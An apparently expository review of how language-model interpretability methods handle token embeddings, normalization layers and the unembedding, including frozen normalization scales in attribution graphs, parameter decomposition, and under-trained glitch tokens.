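# Embeddings, normalization layers and final-layer mechanisms in the interpretability of language models

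## How a language model turns tokens into predictions

A language model is a neural network that takes in text and assigns a probability to every possible next token. Tokens are whole words, parts of words or single characters. Nearly all current language models are transformers, which pass the text through alternating attention layers and multilayer perceptrons (MLPs). Interpretability research tries to explain what a model does in terms of its internal computations, and most of its methods analyze those two kinds of layer. But a transformer also has a table that turns tokens into vectors at the start, normalization steps that rescale the vectors along the way, and a final matrix that turns them into scores for the next token.

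### From one token to the next

*OPEN-1B* (Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues, 2026) describes a small model that makes a convenient example. Its design borrows from the widely used Llama 3, OLMo 2 and Gemma families, and its makers published the training data and code along with the weights (the numbers learned in training). Its tokenizer cuts text into tokens from a vocabulary of 128,256. Suppose the text so far ends with the word "Barack", and that this word is a single token. The model looks up the token in a table to get its token embedding, a vector of 2,048 learned numbers.

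The embedding starts the residual stream, the vector that the model keeps for each token position and to which every later layer adds its output. The picture comes from Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*. They liken the stream to a communication channel: it does no processing itself, and layers affect one another only through it. Open-1B has 24 blocks, each with one attention layer and one MLP layer. If $x$ is the vector that enters a block, the block computes

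$$h = x + \text{Attention}(\text{RMSNorm}(x)), \qquad h_{\text{out}} = h + \text{MLP}(\text{RMSNorm}(h)).$$

Each layer works on a copy of the residual stream normalized by RMSNorm (formula below), and changes the stream itself only by adding to it.

Only attention carries information between positions. Each attention head (Open-1B has 16 per layer) gives weights to the current and earlier tokens and adds a weighted mix of vectors computed from them to the current token's vector, so the vector at "Barack" may reflect that the text is about an American election. Attention also takes word order into account, because Open-1B rotates each vector that a head compares by an angle that depends on its position.

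The MLP layer works on each position separately. Stolfo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models*, write its basic form as

$$\text{MLP}(x) = W_{\text{out}}\,\phi(W_{\text{in}}x + b_{\text{in}}) + b_{\text{out}},$$

where $\phi$ is a nonlinear function that acts on each entry of its input. A neuron is one entry of the vector that $\phi$ produces. The value of that entry is the neuron's activation, and the matching column of $W_{\text{out}}$ is the direction in which the neuron writes. Neuron 11.2378 of GPT-2 Small, an OpenAI model from 2019 that interpretability researchers still use a great deal, is entry 2378 in layer 11. When its activation is 5, it adds five times its column to the residual stream. Open-1B drops the biases and uses a gated variant with 5,632 neurons per layer, but its neurons add their output in the same way.

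After the last block, the vector at "Barack" is the sum of the embedding and 48 layer outputs. The model normalizes this vector one final time and multiplies it by the unembedding $W_U$, a matrix with one row per vocabulary entry. The results are the logits, one score $z_i$ for each token, and the softmax function turns them into probabilities:

$$z = W_U\,\text{RMSNorm}(x_{\text{final}}), \qquad p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}.$$

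The probabilities depend only on the differences between logits, so adding the same constant to every logit doesn't change the probabilities. If the logit of "Obama" is 1 higher than that of "Hussein", "Obama" is about 2.7 times as probable. The program that runs the model then picks the most probable token or samples one according to the probabilities, appends it to the text, and runs the model again on the result.

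A transformer can make some predictions with only an embedding matrix $W_E$ and an unembedding matrix $W_U$. Elhage and colleagues consider such a "zero-layer" transformer, whose logits come straight from the product $W_U W_E$. Its only input is the current token, so at best it learns how often each token follows each other token, for example that "Obama" often follows "Barack". Every larger transformer also contains this product, because the residual stream carries the embedding to the unembedding along with the layers' outputs. In Open-1B, the two matrices hold about 0.53 billion of the 1.61 billion parameters, a third of the model.

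Other models depart from this plan in places. Open-1B itself has an extra normalization between the embedding and the first block. *MedLLM* (2026) describes a model of 0.1 billion parameters that normalizes each layer's output instead of its input, and that uses a single matrix as both embedding and unembedding. A bigger change comes from DeepSeek-AI (2026), in *DeepSeek-V4*, where several parallel residual streams replace the single one. The smaller model of that series has four streams, 43 layers and a width of 4,096, according to *How Does mHC Use Its Residual Streams?* (2026). If $s_1, \dots, s_4$ are the streams before a layer $F$, stream $i$ becomes

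$$s_i' = \sum_j b_{ij}\,s_j + c_i\,F\Big(\sum_j a_j\,s_j\Big).$$

The numbers $a_j$ mix the streams into one input for the layer, $c_i$ sets how much of the layer's output goes to stream $i$, and the $b_{ij}$ mix the streams with one another. The model computes all these numbers partly from the streams themselves, so the final state is no longer a plain sum of the layers' outputs. Nearly all interpretability work on embeddings and normalization concerns the older, single-stream design.

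### LayerNorm and RMSNorm

Normalization keeps the numbers inside a deep network from growing or shrinking out of control during training. GPT-2 and other early transformers use LayerNorm, which Ba, Kiros and Hinton (2016) proposed in *Layer Normalization*:

$$\text{LN}(x) = \frac{x-\mu}{\sigma}\odot\gamma + \beta, \qquad \mu = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} x_j, \qquad \sigma = \sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}(x_j-\mu)^2+\epsilon}.$$

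The width of the vector is $n$, $\odot$ means entry-by-entry multiplication, and $\epsilon$ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. Training sets the gain vector $\gamma$ and the bias $\beta$. The divisor $\sigma$ is the normalization scale. LayerNorm computes the mean and spread from the single vector at each position, both in training and in use. Batch normalization, an older method, computes them across many examples during training and uses fixed estimates afterwards.

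Zhang and Sennrich (2019), in *Root Mean Square Layer Normalization*, suspected that the rescaling does the useful work and that the centring is dispensable. Their RMSNorm leaves out the mean and the bias:

$$\text{RMSNorm}(x) = \frac{x}{\text{RMS}(x)}\odot\gamma, \qquad \text{RMS}(x) = \sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} x_j^2}.$$

In practice, the RMSNorm formula also has a small $\epsilon$ under the square root. In the original paper's experiments, RMSNorm performed about as well as LayerNorm and cut running time by 7% to 64%.

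The vector $x = (7, 1, 1, 7)$ shows how LayerNorm and RMSNorm differ when every gain is 1 and there is no bias. Its mean is 4, the centred vector is $(3, -3, -3, 3)$ and $\sigma$ is 3, so LayerNorm gives $(1, -1, -1, 1)$. The root mean square of $x$ is 5, so RMSNorm gives $(1.4, 0.2, 0.2, 1.4)$. Doubling $x$ doubles both $\sigma$ and the root mean square, so neither result changes. The two methods give the same result for a vector whose mean is already zero.

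### What folds into neighbouring weights

Much of this computation is constant once training ends, and researchers can merge the constant part into the next weight matrix without changing any output. Elhage and colleagues explain why. Subtracting the mean amounts to multiplying by the fixed matrix $M = I - \frac{1}{n}\mathbf{1}\mathbf{1}^{\top}$, where $\mathbf{1}$ is the vector of all ones, and applying the gain amounts to multiplying by a diagonal matrix. For a layer that starts by computing $W\,\text{LN}(x) + b$, this gives

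$$W\,\text{LN}(x) + b = \frac{1}{\sigma(x)}\,\big[\,W\,\text{diag}(\gamma)\,M\,\big]\,x + \big(b + W\beta\big).$$

The square bracket is a new weight matrix and the round one a new bias. Centring, gain and bias have disappeared as separate steps. The same algebra works at the end of the model, with $W_U$ in the place of $W$. For RMSNorm there is only the gain to fold. (A model that shares one matrix between embedding and unembedding needs a separate copy for this, since the gain belongs only in the unembedding.)

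Centring can also be folded into the weights that write to the residual stream. Guo, Yue and colleagues (2026), in *Enjoy Your Layer Normalization with the Computational Efficiency of RMSNorm*, prove that if every column of a weight matrix sums to zero, the matrix's output has mean zero for any input, so a later centring step changes nothing. If everything that writes to the stream is treated this way, including the embedding, LayerNorm equals RMSNorm exactly. They aimed to make models faster, and got speed-ups of 2% to 12% with identical predictions. The result is also useful for interpretability, because it lets findings about the division in one method carry over to the other.

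Only the factor $1/\sigma(x)$ remains. It depends on $x$, the sum of everything the model has added at that position, so no fixed matrix can reproduce it. The one exception is at the very start. A normalization that acts directly on the embedding has only as many possible inputs as the vocabulary has tokens, so one can compute all its outputs in advance, division included, and store them as a new table. This works for Open-1B's extra normalization and for the one before its first attention layer, whose input still depends only on the current token. From the first MLP layer onwards, the stream also contains what attention has brought in from other positions, so the division has to stay.

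### Measuring what a component does

Entropy, $H = -\sum_i p_i \log p_i$, measures how spread out the model's token probabilities are. It is 0 when one token has all the probability, and 11.8 (with natural logarithms) when all 128,256 tokens of Open-1B's vocabulary are equally likely. Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, measured an average entropy of 2.86 for GPT-2 Medium, which is about the uncertainty of an even choice among 17 tokens. Calibration is how closely a model's probabilities match how often it is right. When a well-calibrated model gives its top token a probability of 70%, that token is correct about seven times in ten. Low entropy is a problem only when the model is wrong more often than its probabilities imply.

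Researchers use ablation to learn what a component contributes. They replace its output with zero, its average or a value from another input, and see what changes. Stolfo and colleagues use the average. If a last-layer neuron has activation $n_i$ on some input, average activation $\bar{n}_i$ and output column $w_i$, ablating it changes the final residual vector $x$ to $x + (\bar{n}_i - n_i)\,w_i$. For example, if the activation is 5 and the average is 1, ablation subtracts $4w_i$ from $x$.

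One neuron can respond to several unrelated things, so many researchers look instead for components called sparse features, which are directions that are each active on only a few inputs. For example, a feature might be active on the names of rivers and close to zero on everything else. A sparse autoencoder finds these features by learning to reconstruct a layer's vector from a few directions in a large dictionary. A transcoder also uses only a few directions at a time, but learns to compute an MLP layer's output from its input.

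Changing the final residual vector can also change the final normalization scale, so researchers who alter a component have to decide whether to recompute the scale. The component's full effect is the change in output when they recompute the scale, and its frozen-scale effect is the change when they hold the scale at its recorded value.

Freezing the normalization scale can give a very different measure of a component's effect than recomputing it. For example, suppose a model of width four has only two tokens, A and B, whose logits are the first and second entries of the normalized vector. Before the last component acts, the residual stream holds $(7, 1, 1, 7)$. The component adds $(0, 0, 0, 18)$, giving $(7, 1, 1, 25)$, whose root mean square is 13. The logits are then 7/13 and 1/13, and A has a probability of 61%. If the component is removed with the scale frozen at 13, neither logit changes,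 so the measured effect is zero. If the scale is recomputed, it drops to 5, the logits become 1.4 and 0.2, and A's probability rises to 77%. The component had lowered the model's confidence by increasing the scale, without changing either entry that the unembedding uses.

Readers of the literature need to watch the phrase "direct effect" here, because two of the main papers use it in opposite ways. For Stolfo and colleagues it means the frozen-scale effect. They count the scale as an intermediate step between neuron and output, so whatever passes through it is indirect, and they call the full effect the "total effect". Baroni and colleagues count only later components as intermediate steps and treat the final normalization as part of the output. With $r$ for the final residual vector and $c$ for the component's output, their direct effect is

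$$\text{DE}(c) = \text{LN}(r)\,W_U - \text{LN}(r-c)\,W_U,$$

which recomputes the scale and is therefore the full effect. Their frozen-scale quantity goes by the name of direct logit attribution: multiply $c$ by the unembedding and use the recorded scale. The papers also differ in what they measure. Stolfo and colleagues average the absolute change in the model's loss (its prediction error) after mean ablation, while Baroni and colleagues subtract the component entirely and compare logits, so a figure from one does not translate into a figure from the other.

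The four-number example is artificial, with values chosen to make the gap large. Experiments are needed to determine how large such gaps are in trained models, and what the embedding table and the unembedding contribute to a model's behaviour. Interpretability methods usually leave these components out or hold them fixed, which raises the question of what researchers miss when they analyse only the attention and MLP layers.

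## What circuit methods omit, freeze or treat as endpoints

A circuit is a set of components that together produce one of a model's behaviours, such as closing a bracket or recalling a capital city. Methods for finding circuits start by breaking the model into parts, and they handle the token embedding, the normalization layers and the unembedding in one of three ways. Some omit a site, which means that the model still runs it but the method doesn't divide it into parts. Some treat a site as an endpoint, tracing influences from the embedding or to the logits without analysing the embedding or unembedding matrix itself. Others linearize a site, replacing a nonlinear step with a linear one that is correct for the input under study. Freezing the normalization scale is an example of linearization.

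A linearized step is harder to notice than an omission, which can be found by counting parameters. Linearization still yields a number for every component, but those numbers can be wrong as soon as something in the model changes.

### A decomposition that omits the embedding and unembedding

Most circuit methods divide up a model's activations. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, divide up the weights instead. Most of the team's core members work at Goodfire, an interpretability company, and they call the method adversarial parameter decomposition (VPD). It writes each weight matrix as a sum of rank-one matrices and a small remainder:

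$$W = \sum_c u_c v_c^{\top} + \Delta.$$

Each rank-one part reads one direction of its input, $v_c$, and writes one direction, $u_c$. Only a few parts should matter for any one token. To identify them, a second network learns to assign each part an importance between 0 and 1 at each position. Training scales down the unimportant parts by varying amounts, some chosen at random and some by searching for the most damaging combination, and penalizes any change in the model's output. If this works, one can remove any combination of unimportant parts with little effect on the output, and explanations of different inputs will be consistent with each other.

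The researchers trained a small model for the purpose, with four layers, a width of 768 and RMSNorm. Each layer has six weight matrices, four in attention and two in the MLP. The method split the model's 24 matrices into 38,912 parts. About 10,000 of these were in use, and on average 205 mattered at any one position.

Bushnaq and colleagues left the embedding and unembedding out of their decomposition. In this model a single matrix serves as both, with 768 numbers for each of 50,277 tokens, or 38.6 million parameters. The 24 decomposed matrices have 28.3 million parameters in total, so the omitted matrix holds about 58% of the model. The share is usually smaller in larger models, though it is still a third in Open-1B.

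The next table gives the reconstruction results. Its last column shows what share of its training run the original model had completed when it reached the same loss. Loss falls very slowly late in training, so a small rise in loss corresponds to a large amount of lost training.

| What runs in place of the 24 matrices | Loss | Training compute recovered |
|---|---|---|
| The original matrices | 2.71 | 100% |
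| All parts, without the remainder | 2.72 | 82% |
| All parts, with unimportant ones scaled down at random | 2.84 | 27% |
| Only parts with importance above 0 | 2.94 | 12% |
| Only parts with importance above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8% |

The parts are less robust when a search picks the most damaging way to scale down the unimportant ones. Bushnaq and colleagues measured the damage as KL divergence, which is 0 when two probability distributions are identical and grows as they move apart. It reached 0.83 after 20 search steps, 25.3 after 160 and 40.2 after 320, compared with about 67 when all the weight matrices are set to zero. They want more robustness than this, but they don't think complete robustness is desirable, because a strong enough search can exploit random noise in circuits that an input doesn't use.

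All these tests keep the original embedding, RMSNorm layers and unembedding, so these add no error. The results measure how well the parts replace 24 matrices in an otherwise intact model. Bushnaq and colleagues compare their 8% to 27% with the 10% that an earlier sparse autoencoder recovered when it replaced one layer of GPT-4, and they point out that their method decomposes "the whole model". It does decompose the layers, but these hold only 42% of the parameters.

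Leaving out the embedding can reasonably be defended because the table is already divided into parts. Each row is a rank-one matrix active only for its own token, and each token selects exactly one row, so no learned decomposition could use fewer parts per position. But this doesn't explain what a row contains, and the argument doesn't apply to the unembedding, where every row contributes to every prediction. For each token, this model multiplies by 28.3 million weights in its layers and 38.6 million in its unembedding.

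The omitted matrix also serves as an endpoint when Bushnaq and colleagues trace circuits. For a prompt beginning "The princess lost", the model gives "her" a probability of 0.586 as the next word. One of the two main pathways starts at the embedding of "princess", passes through two parts in the first MLP layer and two in the last attention layer, and ends at the output for "her". The parts have descriptions, such as being active on female names, but the researchers don't analyse what the embedding of "princess" supplies to the first of them. In another experiment, they edited one part by hand to make the model complete every emoticon with "o", as in a surprised face. They replaced the direction in which the part writes with the unembedding's direction for "o", so the edit relied on the omitted matrix to map directions to tokens.

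When VPD tests its parts, the model recomputes every normalization scale with the altered weights instead of freezing it, so the losses in the table include any effect of a changed scale. But VPD never treats the scale itself as a part. Bushnaq and colleagues describe RMSNorm as nonlinear "but not very functionally expressive", and hope that its role will be easy to work out. One of their results suggests that it deserves closer study. On a prompt that ends with an angle bracket still open, the model gives the closing bracket a probability of 0.547. Removing all but one of the relevant output parts of the last attention layer lowers this only to 0.498. Removing the last one essentially destroys the prediction, and Bushnaq and colleagues think the likely reason is that this part sets the typical size of activations. If so, it probably works at least partly through the normalization scale,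 because any component that lengthens the residual vector shrinks everything else that the next layer reads.

### How an attribution graph is built

*Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey et al., 2025) uses the same sites as endpoints and also linearizes the normalization. The researchers, who work at Anthropic, applied their method to the company's Claude 3.5 Haiku and to an 18-layer research model. The method produces an attribution graph, which maps the linear influences between input tokens, internal features and output logits for one prompt.

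They first train a cross-layer transcoder. Each of its features reads the residual stream at one layer and helps reconstruct the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. The largest version for the 18-layer model has 10 million features, with an average of 88 active per token. When this transcoder replaced the MLP layers, the model's top prediction stayed the same on about half of the test prompts.

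That is too inaccurate for studying a particular prompt, so the researchers build a corrected version for each prompt, called a local replacement model. They run the original model on the prompt, record its attention patterns and normalization scales, and hold both fixed. They also add back the difference between the real MLP output and the transcoder's reconstruction as a constant error term. The only remaining nonlinearity is the threshold that determines whether a feature is active.

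The graph has four kinds of node: token embeddings, active features, error terms and output logits. If feature $s$ has activation $a_s$ and the fixed linear path from $s$ to $t$ has strength $w_{s \to t}$, the edge between them is

$$A_{s \to t} = a_s\, w_{s \to t}, \qquad h_t = \sum_s A_{s \to t},$$

where $h_t$ is the input to feature $t$ before its threshold. The edges into a feature add up exactly to that input. Embeddings and error terms have only outgoing edges, and logits have only incoming ones.

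When a prompt introduces "The National Digital Analytics Group" and then opens a bracket with the letter N, the model completes the acronym with "DAG". In the graph, edges run from the tokens "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group" to features for those words, then to features that promote words with the right letter in the right place, then to features for saying "DAG", and finally to the logit. The full graph can have millions of edges, so a pruning step keeps only the nodes and edges that most influence the logits. Pruning typically removes 90% of the nodes and loses about 20% of the explained behaviour.

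The last step shows most clearly how the frozen scale enters. Let $x = \sum_k c_k$ be the final residual vector, written as a sum of contributions, let $w_i$ be the row of the unembedding for token $i$ with the gain folded in, and let $\sigma$ be the final normalization scale. For a model with RMSNorm,

$$z_i = \frac{w_i \cdot x}{\sigma} = \sum_k \frac{w_i \cdot c_k}{\sigma}.$$

Each term is the direct logit attribution of one contribution. The formula is exact, but it takes $\sigma$ as given, even though $\sigma$ depends on every $c_k$.

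### Why an exact match is weak evidence

On the prompt under study, the local replacement model reproduces every activation and logit of the original model, because the error terms supply whatever the transcoder misses and the scales and attention patterns are frozen at the values the original model computed. Even a transcoder with no active features would give an exact match, because the error terms would then supply the entire MLP output.

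A model with a frozen normalization scale can stop matching the original once an activation changes. Suppose an intervention makes the final residual vector 10% longer without changing its direction. In the original model, the normalization scale also rises by 10%, so the logits stay the same. With a frozen scale, the gaps between logits grow by 10%, and the model appears to become more confident. Ameisen and colleagues compare their local model to a Taylor approximation, which agrees with a function close to one point. For normalization, this comparison slightly overstates the local model's accuracy. A first-order Taylor approximation matches the function's value and slope at that point, whereas a frozen scale gives the wrong slope for any change that lengthens or shortens the vector.

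The researchers therefore tested the local model by altering the activations at a single position in both models and comparing the changes that followed. One layer later, the two sets of changes had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 (1 means the same direction) and a normalized squared error of about 0.4. Over the following layers, the direction of the changes became gradually less accurate, while the errors in their size became "catastrophically" large, and more so for transcoders with more features.

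Ameisen and colleagues suspect that the missing normalization is why the sizes are so wrong. This is plausible because, in the original model, a perturbation that lengthens the residual vector also raises the next normalization scale, which shrinks the next layer's input. The local model leaves out this reduction. But the test doesn't isolate normalization, because the transcoder's errors also contribute to the gap. The researchers froze the attention patterns in both models, so attention can't explain the gap, and the test doesn't capture any error that freezing attention would add. Other researchers have separately measured the error from freezing the normalization scale, and the section on normalization layers describes their results.

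Other checks came out better. Over 20 prompts, the influence of one feature on another in the graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the effect of removing the first feature from the original model. The researchers also confirmed many individual pathways by suppressing groups of features. They point out that with attention frozen, an experiment is almost bound to confirm a single edge, so only the later links in a chain are really tested. They often had to push features to negative multiples of their normal values before the output changed much, which they take as a sign that their experiments capture the mechanisms incompletely.

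The paper's limitations section discusses frozen attention patterns at length but has no heading for frozen normalization. An appendix notes that the residual vector grows exponentially from layer to layer in many models. Ameisen and colleagues saw the same growth in their 18-layer model. The appendix repeats a conjecture by Heimersheim and Turner that this growth is useful because a layer can write new information at a larger size instead of erasing old information. The normalization scale then rises and the old information fades, so the model has to repeatedly amplify anything it needs to keep. If the conjecture is right, normalization is part of how a model suppresses old information. A graph with frozen scales can't show this, because the fading weakens some edges but no node represents its cause.

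### What the simplifications buy

The main argument for freezing is that it makes attribution well defined. With every scale and attention pattern fixed, the influence of one feature on another is a single number that doesn't depend on what the other features do. Without freezing, the credit each component gets depends on the order in which the components are added. In the four-number example of the previous section, token A ended with a logit of 0.54. Under a frozen scale, the earlier vector, $(7, 1, 1, 7)$, gets all the credit and the last component gets none. If the two are added in order and the scale is recomputed each time, the earlier vector gets 1.40 and the last component gets −0.86. Only the second account shows that the last component lowered the logit, but both add up to exactly 0.54, so an exact sum isn't evidence that an account describes the mechanism.

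Freezing also keeps the computation manageable. One backward pass through the model gives all the edges into a node, so the computation grows in proportion to the number of active features. Including attention patterns would take much more computation because they depend on pairs of features, one at the attending position and one at the position it attends to, and the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of features.

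This argument is weaker for normalization. Under RMSNorm the squared scale divides exactly among the contributions, because

$$\sigma^2 = \frac{x \cdot x}{n} = \sum_k \frac{c_k \cdot x}{n}.$$

In the example, $x = (7, 1, 1, 25)$ and $x \cdot x = 676$. The earlier vector accounts for 226 of this and the last component for 450, or two thirds. With little extra computation, a graph could include a node for each scale, with shares like these as its incoming edges. This would show which components set the scale, but only for one prompt, and the shares would not measure the effect of an intervention. Removing the last component lowers the squared scale by 85%, not by two thirds.

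A graph needs endpoints, and tokens are something people can read, but the method then counts the endpoints as explained. Ameisen and colleagues rate a graph partly by its replacement score, the share of influence on the logits that traces back to token embeddings rather than error terms. On a prompt that the model completes with "telephone", the cross-layer transcoder scored 0.61 and a simpler design with a separate transcoder for each layer scored 0.37. The score is a fair way to compare transcoders, but a perfect score would mean only that every path leads back to some row of the embedding table, without explaining what that row contains.

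At the output end of the model, treating the logits as the endpoint and freezing the normalization scale can together hide a feature's effect. If a last-layer feature writes only to directions that the unembedding ignores, like the last component in the four-number example, its edge to every logit is zero, however much it changes the model's confidence. Pruning ranks nodes by their influence on the logits, so such a feature is among the first removed.

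When a circuit method freezes attention patterns, its graph doesn't show why the model attended to a particular token. Suppose a text mentions visiting Aunt Sally, and a later sentence breaks off at "Aunt". The model predicts "Sally", and the graph contains a strong edge from the earlier "Sally" to the output. But it doesn't show that the model attended to the earlier "Sally" because that word also followed "Aunt". Ameisen and colleagues found many cases in which this omission makes their graphs "essentially useless".

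### Which sites later methods cover

Several groups have since reproduced attribution graphs on open models, including versions of Gemma, Llama and Qwen. A review by Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues at five organizations reports that the graphs generally look sensible. In Gemma 2, a question about the capital of the state that contains Dallas activates features for Texas and then features for saying "Austin", and there are also direct paths from Dallas to Austin. The review also describes an extension that accounts for attention computations, so researchers have begun to unfreeze one of the two frozen steps. The review's list of limitations includes error terms that can block the important paths, transcoders that can break up geometric structure in the model's representations, and the restriction of each graph to a single prompt, but it does not include the frozen steps.

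*Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction* (Yan, Huang and colleagues, 2026) presents a newer method that, like VPD, works on the weights. It approximates a weight matrix $W$ by a product $AB$ of two matrices that are mostly zeros. Each column of $A$ and the matching row of $B$ form a unit that reads from a few coordinates and writes to a few others. To test a circuit, Yan and colleagues keep its units active, set all other units to their average activations, and measure how much of the behaviour remains. They then set the circuit's units to their averages, keep the others active, and measure again. The method needs less than 1% of the data that transcoders and VPD use for the same accuracy. Yan and colleagues also ran VPD on single matrices. Its original form didn't reach the accuracy they needed to compare circuits, so they used a variant that reconstructs activations.

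In their largest test of coverage, Yan and colleagues replaced all 48 attention and MLP matrices of GPT-2 Small at once and adjusted the replacements' nonzero values while keeping every other parameter fixed. They call this full-model replacement, but as in Goodfire's work, the phrase refers only to the layers. The fixed parameters include the matrix that GPT-2 Small uses as both embedding and unembedding, which holds about 39 million of the model's 124 million parameters. Mathematically, either method could be applied to it too, because an unembedding is an ordinary weight matrix that can be split into rank-one parts or sparse factors.

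Yan and colleagues list only one approach that applies to a whole model. In sparse pretraining, which Gao and colleagues proposed in 2025, researchers train a model from scratch with most of its weights held at zero, so that its circuits are small from the start. This takes 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as training an ordinary dense model of similar ability. Because it produces a different model, it doesn't explain the dense models that people already use.

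## Token embeddings: what the lookup table can hold

The token embedding is the simplest site that circuit methods leave out. Each row of the table belongs to one token, so the row for "bank" is the same after "river" as after "savings". A row can distinguish its token from others, but it can't by itself produce behaviour that depends on context, such as answering in French only when the user has written in French.

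Still, every later layer depends on the rows. If two tokens had identical rows, the model would respond to them identically in every text. The table and the layers can therefore jointly produce a conditional behaviour. The row supplies a signal, and the attention and MLP layers determine when it has an effect.

The word "embedding" can also mean a vector that a transformer outputs to represent its whole input. *EmbeddingGemma 2* (2026), for example, describes a model that turns texts, images and videos into such vectors so that a program can compare them. A row of the embedding table, by contrast, enters the model before any layer has run.

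Some models use the same matrix for embedding and unembedding (tied embeddings), while others, including Open-1B, use separate, untied matrices. Six of the 24 models in the main results of *Fishing for Magikarp* (Land and Bartolo, 2024) are tied. Tying restricts what the table can represent. Let $e_i$ be the row for token $i$. If only this row reaches the output, a tied model with RMSNorm gives token $j$ the score $e_j^{\top}\text{diag}(\gamma)\,e_i$, divided by the normalization scale. Swapping $i$ and $j$ leaves this product unchanged. Apart from the scale, "Barack" would therefore get the same score after "Obama" as "Obama" gets after "Barack", so the layers have to supply the difference between the two orders.

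### The direct path in a one-layer model

The zero-layer transformer described earlier has only the direct path from embedding to unembedding, and uses it to predict which tokens usually follow the current one. In a model with layers, training adjusts all the paths together, so the direct path need not make good predictions by itself.

In *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) of Anthropic measured what the direct path contributes. They trained a one-layer transformer with a width of 256 and a vocabulary of 4,096 tokens. The model has no normalization, so there is no scale to freeze, and the direct path is exactly a fixed table with one score for every pair of tokens.

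Their main example is the word ACETYLCHOLINE, in capitals. After the token "IN", the model correctly predicts "E", although no single path ranks "E" first. The direct path, which in this comparison includes a vector for the position in the text, gives its highest score to "Mrs", attention to "ely", and the MLP to "ATION". "E" has the highest combined score because all three give it a fairly high score.

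The row for "IN" gives its highest direct score to "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training data. Whenever this score has an effect, it makes the prediction worse. Turner and colleagues attribute this error to compression. The embedding and unembedding together have about 2.1 million numbers, while the table of pairs has 16.8 million entries, so training can't set each entry separately. Raising a useful score also shifts others, and there is little pressure to correct an error that rarely affects the output.

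To find out which scores matter, they estimate how far the output probabilities would move if a score were zero. For a direct score $w$ from a token to output $j$, the estimate is

$$\text{effectiveness}(w) = \tfrac{1}{2}\,w^2\;\mathbb{E}\big[\,s^2\,p_j(1-p_j)\,\big],$$

where $s$ is 1 if the token is the current one and 0 otherwise, $p_j$ is the probability of output $j$, and the average runs over the training text. Even a large score has little effect if other paths keep $p_j$ close to zero. By this measure, the score for "utions" is about a thousand times weaker than the strongest scores from "IN". The two strongest are for "T" and "E", which make sense in a text in capitals. Someone who multiplied the two matrices and looked only at the largest entries would have got the wrong idea of what this row does.

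Rows also affect the output through the layers, and this can be harder to trace. One MLP feature in the model is active on line breaks inside lists of declarations in computer code. The row for the line-break token contributes very little to this activation, while the rows for other whitespace tokens make the largest negative contributions. Attention brings in similar evidence of surrounding code at all these tokens, but the negative contributions mostly cancel it at the other whitespace tokens. Here the rows set how much evidence from the context the feature needs, and seeing this requires knowing what attention supplies.

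### Rows that training hardly touched

Some rows contain almost nothing that the model has learned. Developers usually build the tokenizer separately, from a smaller collection of text, so the vocabulary can include tokens that rarely or never appear in the model's training data. Researchers call these glitch tokens, or under-trained tokens, and the best-known example is "SolidGoldMagikarp".

Land and Bartolo found several ways in which such tokens arise. Tokenizers build long tokens by merging shorter ones, and they keep the intermediate pieces. GPT-2's vocabulary contains "TheNitrome", although in the text it came from, it is nearly always part of the longer token "TheNitromeFan". A single document can also be enough to create a token. In the published data used to build the tokenizer of StarCoder2, a code model, "Ostschwizertütsch" and other Swiss German words came from one file of Wordle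 answers sorted by dialect. The model's training data matters too. "SolidGoldMagikarp" was a confirmed case in GPT-J and Phi-2, which reuse GPT-2's tokenizer but were trained on other text, but not in GPT-2 itself.

The weights reveal many of these tokens. In an untied model, a token that is missing from a training step sends no gradient to its input row. The only thing that may change the row is weight decay, which multiplies weights by a number slightly below 1 at each step. With learning rate $\eta$ and decay strength $\lambda$, a row that starts as $e_0$ and never occurs becomes

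$$e_T = (1-\eta\lambda)^T e_0$$

after $T$ steps. If $\eta$ is 0.0003 and $\lambda$ is 0.1, the row shrinks to about 5% of its original length in 100,000 steps, so a very short row is a sign of an unused token. Output rows behave differently, because all of them influence the prediction at every step. Training pushes the rows of tokens that are never correct in a shared direction, away from the average output vector. For tied models, Land and Bartolo therefore average the rows of tokens known to be unused and look for other rows that point the same way.

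Land and Bartolo checked these indicators on OLMo v1.7, whose developers could supply token counts from its training data. Row length and direction both tracked how often a token had occurred, over the whole range from unused to very common. They then prompted the model to repeat each token, and counted a token as confirmed under-trained if its probability stayed below 1% in every prompt. Testing 49,575 tokens confirmed 191, while testing only the 2% with the most suspicious rows confirmed 175. Across all the models, typically between 0.1% and 1% of the vocabulary was severely under-trained.

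How well row length identifies unused tokens depends on how the developers trained the model. The first version of OLMo was trained without weight decay, so the embedding rows of unused tokens didn't shrink, and those tokens could be identified only from their output rows. DeepSeek (2026) also trained the embeddings of DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash without weight decay, so an unused row there should keep roughly its initial length.

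RMSNorm divides a vector by its own size, so even a short row reaches the first attention layer as a vector of normal size, unless it is so short that the constant $\epsilon$ dominates. Weight decay shortens the random starting vector without turning it, so the normalized vector still points in a random direction. This may be one reason why the resulting behaviour is so erratic, and it would fit with the finding in *GlitchProber* (2024) that glitch tokens trigger abnormal attention patterns and MLP activations. *Glitch Tokens in Large Language Models* (2024) reports that glitch tokens also tend to cluster in embedding space, as one would expect of rows that have all shrunk towards zero or drifted the same way.

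When Land and Bartolo gave such tokens to OpenAI's models from before GPT-4o, the models often produced a different string and then failed to distinguish it from the original, or repeated themselves endlessly. One rare character appeared to make GPT-4o end its answer. *GlitchPatch* (Tang, Qi and colleagues, 2026) reports a less obvious error, in which a model correctly describes "fort awesome" as an icon library but describes "fortawesome", a single glitch token, as a game about building forts.

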